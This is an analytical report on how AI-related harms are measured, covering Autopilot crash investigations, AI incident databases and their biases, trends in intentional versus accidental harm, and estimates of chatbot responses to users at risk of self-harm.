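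In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that limitations in Autopilot had caused it to steer the car out of its lane. The driver did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot.

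NHTSA found the same problem in a much larger investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the warnings were adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

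NHTSA uses "misuse" to mean careless use of the system. The drivers didn't want to hurt anyone, so this report counts these crashes as harm from error. They show how a fairly capable system can create a danger that a worse one wouldn't, since few drivers would play a phone game in a car that drifted out of its lane every minute.

The investigations don't show that Autopilot increased crashes overall, because NHTSA had no reliable figure for how many miles people drove with Autopilot on and couldn't count the crashes it prevented. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. This suggests that harm from errors might fall very little while a system still needs a driver to supervise it, then fall sharply once it can drive safely without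 supervision.

### Databases of AI incidents

For most other kinds of AI, the public record consists mainly of news stories. Volunteers send stories about AI-related harm to the AI Incident Database, and human editors combine reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose software gathers clusters of news articles and uses language models to classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or neither. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026 and the OECD monitor held 9,218.

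The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI. This includes both errors and misuse, so a rise in total incidents doesn't show which has increased.

A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify incidents already collected by the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600. The tracker labels an incident intentional if the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and unintentional if it was unexpected. A separate label records whether the main cause was a human or an AI system.

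The AI Incident Database's labels for intent and cause resemble the distinction between error-driven and intent-driven harm but don't match it. In one set of 988 classified incidents, the database lists 560 (57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as other. It lists the main cause as AI in 699 incidents, humans in 281 and something else in eight. At least 127 incidents must be labelled both intentional and mainly caused by AI, because only 289 of the 988 had a main cause other than AI.

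The definition of an AI cause includes generating harmful content, so a classifier could name AI as the cause of a deepfake that a fraudster ordered. The count of 127 therefore doesn't mean that AI systems formed harmful plans 127 times, and using the total number of incidents attributed to AI to measure goal-driven harm would greatly exaggerate it.

### Whether the intentional share has risen

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 incidents at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300. These totals aren't final, because editors keep adding incidents from past years.

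The share of incidents labelled intentional has risen too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that this share and the share caused by humans both grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. About half of the incidents in the database are now labelled intentional. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

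This is the pattern the split hypothesis predicts. The classification is probably good enough to detect a large change. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models agreed with expert reviewers about intent and cause at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the check covered only ten incidents and two reviewers, so it couldn't rule out moderate errors.

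Changing definitions could easily create a false trend. An older classification in the AI Incident Database labelled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected. The apparent rise from that 4% to the later figures of 42% and about half is not reliable evidence of growing bad intent, because the older scheme covered different incidents, used different categories and left about a quarter of its cases undecided. The MIT trend is more trustworthy because the tracker applies one scheme to every year.

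### Other explanations for the trend

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents combines three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded.

The count in the AI Incident Database grew by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but this alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if use of AI doubled, and rose by 55% if use stayed level. If journalists reported a 55% larger share of incidents, the count could have grown this much with no change in use or harm per use.

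The share of incidents that get recorded is unlikely to stay constant. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and that only a tiny fraction of those stories reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them in English. One frequent contributor said they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. A few volunteers who became interested in deepfake scams could therefore noticeably raise the share of recorded incidents that involve intentional harm.

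An editor of the database told Booth that part of the rise came from growing public interest in AI, which brings in more reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, predicts that individual incidents will get less coverage as AI becomes routine, which could reduce the number of reports. For example, fake celebrity videos are hardly newsworthy now, though they were in 2019.

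Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with these much better records, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, close to zero, and allowing for late news stories raised it only to 0.20. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state records had up to 22 collisions.

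Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's count by the miles driven. The count was flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance. Journalists watch driverless cars closely, so if a database built from news reports can't track the risk from these cars, its trends for fraud and chatbots deserve even less trust.

Duplicates can distort counts further. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a lawsuit and the death that led to it as separate incidents. The AI Incident Database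 can have the opposite problem, because a single entry may cover thousands of people.

Cheaper tools and wider use would also increase the share of incidents that are intentional, even if the best models had not improved, as the evidence on fraud and deepfakes suggested. Abraham and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub. After adjusting for this and for public interest, they found that deepfake incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months.

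They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. March 2022 was also the month a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering made headlines around the world. Bookmarks are a poor measure of how many fakes people make, since someone who bookmarks a program may never use it or may make thousands of images with it. The growth in deepfake abuse is surely real, but these data can't separate the effect of better technology from that of easier access to it.

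### Harms that seldom become incidents

The databases also miss many errors, and they miss some kinds more than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to capture sudden, dramatic events with an identifiable victim, such as a fatal crash, and to miss slow harms spread over many people. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern, so there may never be a news story for the databases to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) similarly argues that criminals exploiting children reaches the news more readily than children gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot.

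Wrongly denied benefits are easy to miss for the same reason. Someone who loses a payment may not know that software made the decision, or may assume the decision was correct. When such errors come to light, they may be counted together as a single incident. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. If the AI Incident Database counted each false accusation separately, the intentional share of its 1,600 incidents would drop from about half to about 2%. Counting every victim of a deepfake or scam separately would raise the share again by an unknown amount.

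The databases therefore can't be used to determine whether errors or bad intentions do more harm. Errors missing from the databases also make the intentional share too high in any one year. They would explain the rise in that share only if the databases had become worse at capturing errors relative to misuse, which is possible, but nobody has measured it.

### Measuring harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues went beyond news reports of self-harm involving chatbots and estimated the harm per conversation. They combined estimates of how many Americans used chatbots with OpenAI's published figures on the share of users whose conversations contained signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on how often different versions of ChatGPT responded badly. The table shows their results.

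| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds even though each conversation became safer. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, especially that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use fell. Nobody knows how many of these conversations led to an injury.

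The figures for individual versions are more informative about capability. The estimated share of bad responses was about 60% for GPT-4o, 20% for GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, and 8% after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October. The first drop came with a more capable model, while the second came from updating the same model within two months. Targeted safety work can evidently change harm per use a great deal without a new generation of models, so comparing generations alone would overstate the effect of capability.

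Mengesha and colleagues had less success with intentional harm. They couldn't classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks usually go unreported. Exposure data are therefore weakest for the kind of harm that should increase if the split hypothesis is correct.

Developers could fill much of this gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect far more complete data on their own systems than any public database has, but have little incentive to share it. The most useful statistic would be incidents per million uses of each model version, counted under one definition of an incident and published with a record of each version's safety training and filters. Waymo could likewise publish crashes per mile by software version.

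A developer could learn even more by giving a new model to a random half of its users for a month and comparing their incidents with those of the other half, who would keep the old model. Publicity and the time of year would affect both groups equally. If the developer also used the same filters for both, the difference in incidents would come from the models, through their safety training as well as their capability.

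That comparison would work well for errors. For misuse, the company would also need to count blocked and failed attempts and watch for criminals who switch to whichever version helps them more. The comparison would still miss harm done with downloaded models, which nobody monitors. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, and investigators can't assign those incidents to any generation of model.
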